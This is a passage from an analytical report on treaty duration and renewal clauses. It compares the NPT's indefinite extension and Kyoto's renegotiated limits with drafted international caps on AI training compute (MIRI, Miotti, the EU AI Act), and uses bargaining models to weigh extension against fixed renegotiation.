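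A majority of the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty could decide on its extension for all of them. The nuclear-weapon states therefore needed the votes of dozens of other countries, but no single country could block an extension, as either government can in a two-party treaty.

The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, six weeks after the anniversary. Many developing countries were disappointed with progress on disarmament and feared that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals forever without having to answer for it. Indonesia and South Africa proposed accepting an indefinite extension in return for a stronger review system and a set of agreed principles on disarmament.

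Christopher Westdal, the Canadian ambassador, described the aim of the resulting package as "permanence with accountability". The package had four parts. The treaty would continue indefinitely. The parties would hold a review conference every five years, preceded by preparatory meetings. They adopted principles and objectives, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by September 1996, negotiations on a treaty about the material used in warheads, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. The fourth part was a resolution endorsing a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Without it, the Arab states would have insisted on a vote on the extension.

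The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided a vote on its extension through careful drafting. By the third week of the conference, Canada had collected at least 90 signatures for indefinite extension, more than half the parties, according to the Acronym Institute. Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, the conference president, then asked the delegates to agree only that a majority existed. States that disliked indefinite extension could accept that wording without endorsing the extension itself. The decision, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1996), states that "as a majority exists" the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely".

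The decision came about two months after the anniversary, but the delay did no harm because nobody treated the treaty as having lapsed. Of the three dates, only this one produced a lasting legal result almost on time. But governments had to agree only on the treaty's duration and some accompanying promises, and did not have to reopen its obligations or ratify anything.

Critics say the states without nuclear weapons gave up their leverage in 1995. Until then, the nuclear-weapon states needed their support to keep the treaty going. Kimball and Rydell think steps the nuclear-weapon states took before the 1995 conference, such as consistent American backing for the test ban, probably helped it succeed. Roland Timerbaev, a Russian ambassador who then headed the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, welcomed the change. He thought the decision had made the nuclear-weapon states somewhat less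 nervous and would let review conferences concentrate on whether governments were keeping their promises. The critics could reply that the nuclear-weapon states had made concessions only because they were nervous.

Later events partly support the critics. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in September 1996, but it has never entered into force, and there is still no treaty on warhead material. The review conferences of 2000 and 2010 agreed on lists of disarmament steps. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Previous Conferences* (2026) records that the parties could not agree on a substantive final document in 2015. Russia blocked the one in 2022. Some governments argue that the extension depended on the promises adopted just before it. This is hard to sustain legally, because the extension's preamble emphasises the other decisions but its operative sentence sets no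 condition.

However, the leverage was weaker than the complaint suggests. The countries without nuclear weapons also relied on the treaty to keep their neighbours from acquiring them, so letting it end would have hurt them too. And once Canada had its 90 signatures, the others could no longer prevent indefinite extension. They could still force a vote, which the nuclear-weapon states wanted to avoid, and the package was roughly in proportion to that remaining leverage.

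Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was permanent, the failure of its 2015 and 2022 review conferences also did not affect its legal force. If the parties had instead extended the treaty by another 25 years in 1995, the next decision would have been due in 2020, when the pandemic forced them to postpone their review conference until 2022.

### The Kyoto Protocol: limits that have to be made again

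The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, has no expiry date, but its emission limits do. Under Article 3, which the Asia Pacific Energy Portal reproduces, developed countries had to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level in a first period from 2008 to 2012. Each had a percentage, and its limit for the whole period was

percentage × 1990 emissions × 5

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92 per cent could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years to 2012. The protocol set no percentages for the years after that. A New START limit of 1,550 warheads could have stayed in force for another year, but a Kyoto limit was a total for particular years, so governments had to set a new one for later years.

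Paragraph 9 of Article 3 of the Kyoto Protocol required the parties to start considering the next limits at least seven years before the first period ended, which meant by the end of 2005. START I had required a meeting only one year before it expired, and New START had no such rule. The Kyoto parties began on schedule, at their first session in late 2005, and set up a working group. They adopted an amendment with limits for 2013 to 2020 at Doha on 8 December 2012, 23 days before the first period ended.

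The limits for the second period were tighter. *Ratification of Multilateral Climate Agreement Gives Boost to Delivering Agreed Climate Pledges* (2020), a press release from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), gives the goal as 18 per cent below 1990 levels for the participating countries, compared with an average of 5 per cent in the first period. Advocates of fixed renegotiation want this kind of tightening, which extending the old percentages would not have produced.

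But renegotiation also gave countries a convenient moment to leave. Japan and Russia had told the UN in December 2010 that they would not take on limits for the second period. New Zealand chose a target outside the protocol. Canada withdrew from the protocol effective 15 December 2012, about two weeks before its limit expired. The United States had never ratified it. That left 37 countries and the European Union with targets, according to the UNFCCC's report on the Doha session (2013).

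The renegotiation also affected surpluses that countries had already built up. A country that had emitted less than its limit could carry the unused amount into the next period, but the Doha decision restricted how governments could use and trade these surpluses. In a note to its target, Ukraine rejected any cancellation of or limit on what it called "legitimately acquired sovereign property".

The amendment then needed acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's parties, or 144 countries. At least 107 of these had to be countries with no target of their own, few of which probably felt much urgency. By late 2017, five years after Doha, 95 had accepted, according to IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 95 Ratifications*. Jamaica and Nigeria supplied the last acceptances needed on 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline for the amendment to enter into force within the period it governed (Climate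 Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020)). Under the 90-day rule in the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020), it took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of that eight-year period.

SORT's warhead limit would also have applied for a single day, but it would have covered only the warheads deployed on that day. Kyoto's limits covered a country's emissions since January 2013, so the parties could still check emissions from the whole period against them once the amendment took effect.

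In the meantime, the Doha decision let parties apply the amendment provisionally. Those that did not were to carry out their commitments under their own laws from 1 January 2013. The UN climate secretariat reported that the countries with targets had applied the amendment provisionally, and that their combined emissions in 2018 were 25.3 per cent below 1990 levels, exceeding the goal of an 18 per cent cut.

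This is a good result for limits that were not yet legally binding, but it is weak evidence that the limits caused the cuts. The countries that took on second-period targets were mostly already willing to cut emissions, and many had seen their emissions fall sharply when communist-era industry collapsed in the early 1990s. The secretariat mainly credits national policies. Most of the countries with targets also belonged to the European Union, which could enforce its own climate laws on its members whether or not the amendment took effect. The United States and Russia have no common authority that could do the same.

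A climate treaty can also survive the loss of a party, unlike an arms treaty between two states. When Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, the other countries' limits stayed in force and still did some good, because each tonne they did not emit reduced the total. If Russia had withdrawn from New START, the United States would have had little reason to keep its own ceiling for long.

The parties did meet their next deadline. At Durban in 2011 they had decided to negotiate a wider agreement by 2015, to take effect from 2020, and they adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. Under it each government sets its own target, so governments no longer have to agree on one another's. The Kyoto Protocol remains in force, but its parties have never adopted limits for any year after 2020.

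## Duration and renewal clauses in proposals to cap AI development

No international cap on AI development is in force, so none has come up for renewal, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several. These drafts borrow heavily from the arms treaties, including the rule that a party may withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests, but most omit the fixed term.

### What a cap would limit

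Training an AI model takes many small calculations, which developers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). More operations usually produce a more capable model, so most proposals set a threshold for the operations used to train any one model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) surveys these proposals and finds thresholds from 10^21 operations (a 1 followed by 21 zeros) to 10^25. The thresholds differ ten-thousandfold partly because some proposals would ban training above the threshold while others would only regulate it, and partly because little is known about where the danger starts.

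*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a limit on how many chips an owner may run together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, will cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

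The capacity limit backs up the training limit. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so training a model up to the banned level on them would take

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

or two years of running without a break. The same chips would pass 10^22 operations in just over a week, so the capacity limit does much less to stop developers from skipping the approval step.

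The ceiling of 10^24 operations is low by present standards. MIRI's researchers estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that many, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Under the draft, people could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) offers an example with a training limit a thousand times higher, 10^27 operations, and a limit of 10^20 operations per second on running a model, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s.

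Better algorithms will let developers do more under any fixed cap each year, so a draft also needs a way to change the cap.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A cap would need both the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Their governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed on any limits. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a separate channel for serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported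 no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said on 20 November they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He added that this would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, noted that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

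An understanding of this kind restricts how armed forces use AI but not what developers build. Because it is only oral, it has no agreed definition of a major operation, no set duration and no procedure for ending it. The separate promises that followed the expiry of SALT I in 1977 were also informal, but they referred to numerical limits in an agreement both governments had signed.

The United States limits China's computing capacity through its own export rules. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy, and the seller needs a licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those on data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Washington can change these rules at any time, and they do not limit American developers.

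Neither government seems close to accepting a mutual cap. Trump said in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that, in consultations before one international session, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

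### MIRI's draft: unlimited duration

Article XV of MIRI's draft agreement provides that the agreement "shall be of unlimited duration", a phrase Scher and his colleagues took from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They argue for a long halt because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but argue that it might not be enough, and that governments that had prepared for a long halt could still decide later that a shorter one was sufficient.

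They also admit that a treaty with no end date may not last, citing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019.

The draft calls for a review conference every three years after the agreement enters into force, compared with every five years under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conference would assess how the agreement was working but would not decide whether to continue it. A failed conference would therefore leave the cap in place, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty stayed in force after its review conferences failed in 2015 and 2022. Scher and his colleagues think even three years may be too long, given how quickly AI changes.

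The agreement is controlled by an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus, so either country can block a decision. It can amend the agreement for every party, including those without a seat. Other parties may suggest amendments, but the Council need not adopt them.

A technical body under a director-general manages the thresholds. It can test models trained within the limits and propose a lower threshold if they are more capable than expected. The draft is not entirely clear about how an ordinary change takes effect. One article has the technical body "propose" changes, while another lets it make changes that the Council can veto.

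The emergency procedure is clearer. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can change a threshold immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Suppose researchers discover a training method that makes a run of 10^24 operations dangerous, and the director-general lowers the ceiling to 10^23. If China agrees to keep the new limit and the United States does not, the ceiling returns to 10^24 after thirty days. The agreement continues by default, but an emergency tightening lapses unless both governments agree to keep it. This protects them from an overzealous official, but it also lets either of them restore a ceiling that the technical body considers unsafe, without withdrawing or giving a reason.

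### Leaving the agreement and lifting the cap

MIRI's draft agreement would let a government leave on twelve months' notice, citing extraordinary events. New START required three months' notice, after which both countries would have been free of its limits. Under MIRI's draft, the departing country would have to spend the year making itself unable to train dangerous models. It would have to place all its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment under control approved by the Council, or make them permanently unusable.

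After that it can still face what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military action, such as air strikes, against AI hardware. The draft treats these as a last resort, and except in emergencies governments are to try sanctions, visa bans and similar pressure first.

Scher and his colleagues explain that withdrawal has to be difficult because other countries might follow the first to leave. But a government that had decided to leave and build superintelligence would have little reason to surrender its chips first. They acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

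Enforcement would be hardest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Council probably could not find either of them in violation without that government's own vote, and air strikes on a nuclear power's data centres would risk a war. The draft mentions but does not adopt stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a proposal on an online forum, goes further by giving an international body and every participating nation significant means of halting dangerous AI development anywhere, so a country that left would still face them.

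The cap could also end because the parties no longer needed it. MIRI's researchers suggest possible conditions for lifting it:

- a research field with years of success in making AI systems do what people intend
- a consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse
- a cautious development project under global monitoring

These conditions appear in the commentary but not in the articles on revision and duration. Under the agreement, the cap ends when the Council's members agree to amend it.

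Readers debated the lack of an exit plan in the comments on *New report*, a forum post about the draft agreement. One answered the objection by saying that the agreement sets up a body able to judge when developers have made a credible case for safety, and that anything more specific would be a pretence. That is a fair answer on the technical judgment, since nobody can now write down the test that a superintelligence should pass. The objection is stronger when applied to the vote to lift the cap, which requires the consent of both Washington and Beijing. A government that was behind in AI might withhold its consent for reasons unrelated to safety.

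MIRI published a shorter account of the fifteen articles, MIRI's *Summary* (2026), in May 2026.

### Two shorter treaties and a twenty-year plan

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has no duration clause. It bans AI systems above 10^24 operations and regulates those above 10^21. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the ban threshold. The draft states that dangerous systems will need fewer operations over time, but it sets no voting rule for these meetings and no procedure for bringing a new threshold into effect. It leaves adjustments to an international agency. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create that agency, with no deadline, and until it existed nobody would have clear authority to change the threshold.

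Miotti puts the condition for lifting the cap in the treaty itself. The agency may lift the cap if there is "compelling evidence" that it can safely build AI at or above human level. As under START I, a party may withdraw by giving six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind its decision.

This draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations may differ from MIRI's because the two count operations differently. Miotti defines an operation as a 32-bit calculation. MIRI counts 16-bit equivalents or total operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. Under Miotti's treaty, a developer training in a 16-bit format could argue that each operation counted as only half. The effective limit therefore depends on the counting rule, as it did for warheads in START I and New START.

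Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, with no fixed level above which all training is banned. Above a threshold they leave open, public testing bodies called AI safety institutes would audit each model during development. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. Presumably the pause would end once the institutes judged the model safe enough.

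The institutes would also set and revise the threshold. This would be quick if they agreed, but the recommendations include no procedure for disagreements. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work, so it is unclear who would represent China in revising the threshold.

The list of provisions includes no term, no review date and no rule on withdrawal. If governments signed a treaty with those gaps, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would fill the last one. A party could withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied it, and then only on twelve months' notice. Omitting a withdrawal rule would therefore make the treaty harder to leave, at least on paper.

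| Draft | Term | Review | Changing the threshold | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Silent | At least once a year | A future agency; no procedure before it exists | Six months' notice and a statement of reasons |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Silent | Silent | AI safety institutes; no rule for disagreement | Silent |
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Every three years | Technical body, subject to American or Chinese veto; emergency changes last 30 days | Twelve months' notice and surrender of large chip clusters |

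The campaign group ControlAI set out its plan in *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti wrote with Tolga Bilge and others. The plan's first phase consists of laws and institutions for countries to adopt at once. If countries carry these out correctly, the measures should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. This figure is an estimate of the delay, not an expiry date. A treaty that ended after twenty years would lapse whether or not anyone had made superintelligence safe, while measures meant to delay it by twenty years might need to stay in force for longer. Governments turning the plan into a treaty would have to choose between a fixed twenty-year term and keeping the measures in force for as long as the delay requires.

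### Calls for a pause

Some proposals ask for a delay without a treaty. The best known is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter set no end date. No leading developer announced a pause, so the question of how to end one never arose.

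Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked in September 2026 for an extra year or two. The length is clearer than in the letter, but the extra time would count from when the technology would otherwise have arrived, a date nobody can observe. To enforce such a delay, governments would have to turn it into a calendar date or a limit on training.

In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic House member, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence, VOA reported. She said this could not wait until 2027, but in the remarks VOA quoted, she did not say how long the pause should last.

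In Aguirre's example in *Keep the Future Human*, the United States pauses first. Its government would ask companies based in the country, doing business there or using American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 operations. It would then press other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. The threat gives other governments a reason to join if they fear American progress more than they value their own. But the example sets no date by which others must comply, so a government that was happy to see the United States stop might pretend to negotiate for as long as it could.

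### A threshold in force: the EU's AI Act

The European Union already has a threshold of this type, with a procedure for changing it and a time limit on the power to do so. Under Article 51 of its 2024 AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act allows developers to train such a model, but they must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

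Scholefield and colleagues write that President Biden's 2023 executive order and a Californian bill also let officials revise a threshold. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and California's governor vetoed the bill, so of the three only the EU's rule is in force.

As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without a new vote on the law itself. The Commission notifies Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each has three months to object, and either can extend that by three more. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

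Article 97 grants this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the term ends, around the end of October 2028. Parliament or the Council can then oppose renewal until about the end of April 2029. Otherwise the power renews for another five years, to the summer of 2034, and so on. Either institution can also revoke it at any time.

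The time limit applies only to the Commission's power, and the threshold has no expiry date. If Parliament opposed renewal in 2029, the threshold of 10^25 operations, or whatever figure was then in force, would remain law and developers would still have to meet their obligations. Changing the figure would take new legislation. By contrast, when New START expired, its limits ended too.

The power also renews by default, as in the variant of the invented treaty that continued unless one side objected. But objecting is harder in the EU than it would be between two states, because opposing a delegated act takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, so no single country can do it.

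The Act leaves more room for argument over whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Commission is to amend it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a smaller training run can then produce a model as capable as a larger run did before. But the Act also defines the capabilities it is concerned with as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. That definition is a reason to raise the threshold as the leading models grow, so that it still covers only them. A treaty meant to stop AI from becoming dangerous could not use that definition, because its ceiling would rise as AI advanced.

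The EU could adopt this procedure partly because a badly set threshold does limited harm. If it is too low, some developers do unnecessary tests and paperwork, and if it is too high, the Commission can still designate an individual model as posing systemic risk. The member states also share a parliament and a court, and none of them had to trust a rival to observe the same limit. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would give a shared body the power to tighten a ban on their own most valuable research, which is why the draft gives each of them a veto.

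## Extension or scheduled renegotiation for an AI cap

Drafters of an AI cap's final clauses can draw on six international agreements and the European Commission's power to change the EU's AI threshold. The table lists the answers to the four questions for each of these seven precedents.

| Agreement | Term | When the final limits applied | If nobody acted | Consent needed to prolong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
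| START I | 15 years | Last 8 years | Lapse | All five parties |
| SORT | Until 31 December 2012 | Never (due on the last day) | Lapse | Both governments |
| New START | 10 years, extended by 5 | Last 8 of the 15 years | Lapse | Both governments |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 5 years | All 5 years | Lapse | No extension clause |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then indefinite | From the start | Disputed | A majority of the parties |
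| Kyoto Protocol, second period | 8 years | All 8 years, but in law only from the last day | No limits for later years | Three-quarters of the parties, for new limits |
| Commission's power under the EU AI Act | 5 years | Not a limit | Renewal | None, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

START I, SORT and New START would each lapse by default, and extending any of them required the consent of both Washington and Moscow. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a majority of the parties could decide on extension for all of them, but the default was less clear. Some developing countries asserted that the treaty would expire automatically in 1995. Graham disputed this in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, citing the treaty's text and negotiating history.

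The binding periods differ mainly because some agreements left time for reductions and others did not. A ban on new training runs above a certain size would need no reduction period, like SALT I's freeze, and would apply for the whole term. A limit on how many chips an owner may run together would need a period for closing or registering existing data centres. Drafters would have to keep that period well short of the term to avoid repeating SORT, whose limit applied only on the day the treaty expired.

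Most replacements came late. New START was 14 months late, SALT II was signed 20 months late, and Kyoto's second set of limits was eight years late. The 1995 decision on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the treaty's obligations unchanged, was only two months late.

### Short terms and uncertain gains

Governments often choose to let agreements end. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2001) explains why a short term can make an agreement more reliable. She models two governments that expect to gain from cooperating but do not know how the gains will be divided. They learn this only by operating the agreement. If they can renegotiate after a while, neither has to risk being stuck with a bad share permanently.

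*Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), a detailed blog summary of Koremenos's article, describes the model. In the simplest version, governments choose between one agreement lasting two periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. Renegotiating takes time and effort, but it lets them realign their shares once they know more. The more uncertain and risk-averse they are, the more they value it. In the full version, they can sign a finite agreement first and a permanent one later, when they have learned enough to stop worrying about their shares.

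The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas for a limited term to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries expected their production to grow. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) argues that the fight over quotas would have been intractable without a limited term. The parties renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 one. The limited term probably also brought in the United States, which disliked cartels but wanted to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War.

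Koremenos also drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection and found that more than half have a finite term. Her book *The Continent of International Law* puts the share at over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. About 60 per cent of the sample dealt with subjects where events outside the parties' control could substantially change who gained, and these agreements were more likely to be finite. One group of coders judged this uncertainty and another recorded the treaty terms, so neither could fit its answers to the other's. In an earlier version of the data, she found this kind of uncertainty in 68 per cent of security agreements, though there were only 25 of them (Koremenos 2009).

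An AI cap would fit the pattern in one respect, since nobody knows how much each country would gain or lose from limiting AI. But according to the blog's summary, the renegotiation in her model takes account of what the parties have learned, not of changes in their bargaining power. If one country pulled ahead in chips or algorithms during the first term, it would renegotiate from a stronger position, and the other might foresee this and refuse a short term.

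In the model, renegotiation is also worth less when too many other things affect the outcome, because the parties learn little about what the agreement did. This is a serious problem for a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe. If five years pass without one, the cap may have worked or the danger may have been smaller than expected. The two governments would learn other things much sooner, such as whether inspectors could find hidden data centres and what the cap cost their companies. A short first term therefore makes more sense as a trial of the inspections than as a test of whether the cap is needed.

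### Why lasting deals are harder to reach

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the American political scientist James Fearon (1998) divides cooperation into two phases. Governments first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and then have to keep one another from cheating on it. Earlier theorists had argued that governments cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a government that cheats can expect retaliation. Fearon agrees about the second phase, but argues that expecting a long future together also makes each government hold out longer for better terms while bargaining, because it will have to live with them for longer.

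In his numerical example, the better version of a deal is worth 20 per cent more to a government than the worse one, say 6 a year instead of 5, and having no deal is worth nothing. Both governments discount the future by 10 per cent a year, and each waits for the other to accept the worse version. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time.

The reasoning behind this figure is short. Waiting another year costs a government the 5 it could have had by giving in. Winning would bring it an extra 1 a year permanently, worth about 10 today. Waiting is therefore worth the cost only if the other side gives in at a rate of about 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 a year. Since either may give in, the combined rate is 1 a year, and the chance of agreement within a year is

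1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63

If the deal lasts only five years and the two sides then bargain again, winning is worth about 3.9 instead of 10. The combined rate rises to about 2.5 a year, the chance of agreement within a year rises to about 92 per cent, and the average wait falls from a year to under five months. But the governments face that wait every time the deal runs out. By the end of the third round they would, on average, have spent about fourteen months without a deal, compared with one year for a permanent deal.

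Drafters can avoid these repeated gaps by keeping the old terms in force during the talks. This tends to weaken the pressure to renegotiate, because a government that likes the old terms loses nothing by waiting.

The evidence for Fearon's prediction is suggestive. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested it on a random sample of agreements and found that those without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as the short-term ones. Governments may choose finite terms more often for subjects that are easy to settle, which could also explain the difference. The arms treaties fit the prediction loosely. Washington and Moscow negotiated SORT, which would constrain them for a day at most, in a matter of months, but signed START I nine years after talks opened in 1982. The duration clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was still under negotiation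 six years after the talks began, according to a later chapter of *The Continent of International Law*.

Fearon also draws evidence on deadlines from trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired in 1967. The administration had not asked Congress to extend it, which probably convinced the other governments that the deadline was firm. In the later Uruguay Round, governments let such deadlines pass three times while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Congress had extended the authority after the first missed deadline. A deadline seems to work when nobody expects an extension, so an extension clause reduces the pressure that a fixed date would create.

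### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Limits on warheads can wait out a delay because 1,550 warheads do much the same damage at the end of a treaty as at the beginning. A compute cap is different. As developers find better algorithms, they need fewer operations to train a model of a given capability. Effective compute measures this by adjusting the number of operations for the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms improve by a factor g each year, a fixed cap of C operations allows, after t years, as much as

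C × g^t

operations would have allowed when the cap began. Take a cap of 10^26 operations and two assumed rates, a slower one in which algorithms improve 3 times a year and a faster one in which they improve 6 times.

| Time with the cap unchanged | Effective compute allowed, at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | Cap that would hold it constant, at 3 times | At 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.6 times | 8.1 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
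| 3 years | 27 times | 216 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 years | 243 times | 7,776 times | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

A five-year extension with the number unchanged, like New START's, would therefore loosen the cap by a factor of 243 or 7,776. To hold effective compute constant at the slower rate, the parties would have to cut the cap to about 4 × 10^23 operations. A gap like the fourteen months between START I and New START would let the old cap allow 3.6 or 8 times as much effective compute, even if both sides kept to it throughout.

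These figures depend on the assumed rates, and estimates of the rate vary. Nobody observes the rate directly, so researchers usually infer it by comparing how many operations models from different years needed to reach the same test score. The result depends on which test and models they choose. Errors in the rate also compound. The results from the two assumed rates differ by a factor of 2 after one year and by a factor of 32 after five.

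A more basic objection is that gains at a fixed capability may not carry over to models more capable than any yet built. A developer can reproduce an existing model's abilities with little compute by training a smaller model on its outputs, and this shows up as algorithmic progress. But it doesn't help the developer surpass the best model available. A cap would also slow improvements that work only at large scale and those that take large experiments to discover.

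This is a good reason to treat 243 as a rough figure, perhaps a high one. But even if only the square root of each year's improvement carried over (so that 3 times a year became 1.7), five years would still loosen the cap by a factor of about 16 at the slower rate and 88 at the faster one. The estimate also errs in the other direction, because developers can improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, and a limit on training operations does not count those improvements.

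SALT I had a similar flaw, because it limited launchers but let both countries put more warheads on each missile. The governments could have switched to counting warheads once inspections allowed it. Regulators have no agreed way to measure an AI model's capability, so they will probably keep limiting computing operations and revising the limit.

### Extension or a fixed date

The argument for extension is that it can preserve limits when relations between governments deteriorate. New START's five-year extension kept its ceilings in force through the invasion of Ukraine and the suspension of inspections, when neither the United States nor Russia could have negotiated a replacement. An AI cap would need similar protection because the United States and China disagree over Taiwan, export controls on chips, and other issues.

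Extending the limits in the arms treaties kept the level of restraint roughly where it was, but extending an AI cap unchanged would loosen that restraint a little every month. A government that wanted a looser cap could get much of what it wanted by agreeing to an extension and declining to discuss the number, and it could still say that it supported the treaty.

A fixed renegotiation date forces the parties to review the level of the cap. It also helps those who fear that a rule written in ignorance will last too long. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, Haftel and Thompson (2018) study treaties that protect foreign investors and argue that governments renegotiate when they learn something new about what a treaty commits them to. Governments would learn such things about an AI cap, and a fixed date would give them an occasion to act on what they learned.

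A missed deadline would be riskier under an AI cap than it was when START I lapsed. Neither side then had much reason to build up, and neither could have done so quickly, but an AI developer could move much faster. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 10^20 operations a second at full output, so it would reach a cap of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Over fourteen months, the length of the gap between START I and New START, it could perform 3.7 × 10^27 operations, or 37 times the cap. Real training runs get less out of their chips, but several companies would be running such centres.

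The parties to an AI cap also could not easily undo what happened in the gap. With nuclear arms, either side could remove the extra warheads from its missiles, and inspectors could check. But once a developer had trained a model above the cap, copies might exist in many places, and its methods and outputs would help in building the next one. A cap restored after fourteen months would start from a more dangerous position than the one that had lapsed.

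A fixed date also gives the government that fears a lapse least a reason to hold out. In Fearon's model, the side that loses less from having no agreement holds out longer and gets the terms it prefers. He finds the same reasoning in the early arms race. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that this gave Washington a bargaining power which "should not be cheaply relinquished". A government that believed it was winning the competition in AI could reason the same way as the date approached, and if both governments believed they were winning, neither would give way.

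Bringing in more countries would help only a little. Fearon points out that a country that holds out in multilateral talks risks the others reaching a deal without it, as France and Germany threatened to do to Britain in the 1980s. That threat works on countries whose participation isn't essential. But the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, could each hold up an AI cap without fearing exclusion.

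### Continuation by default, with scheduled changes

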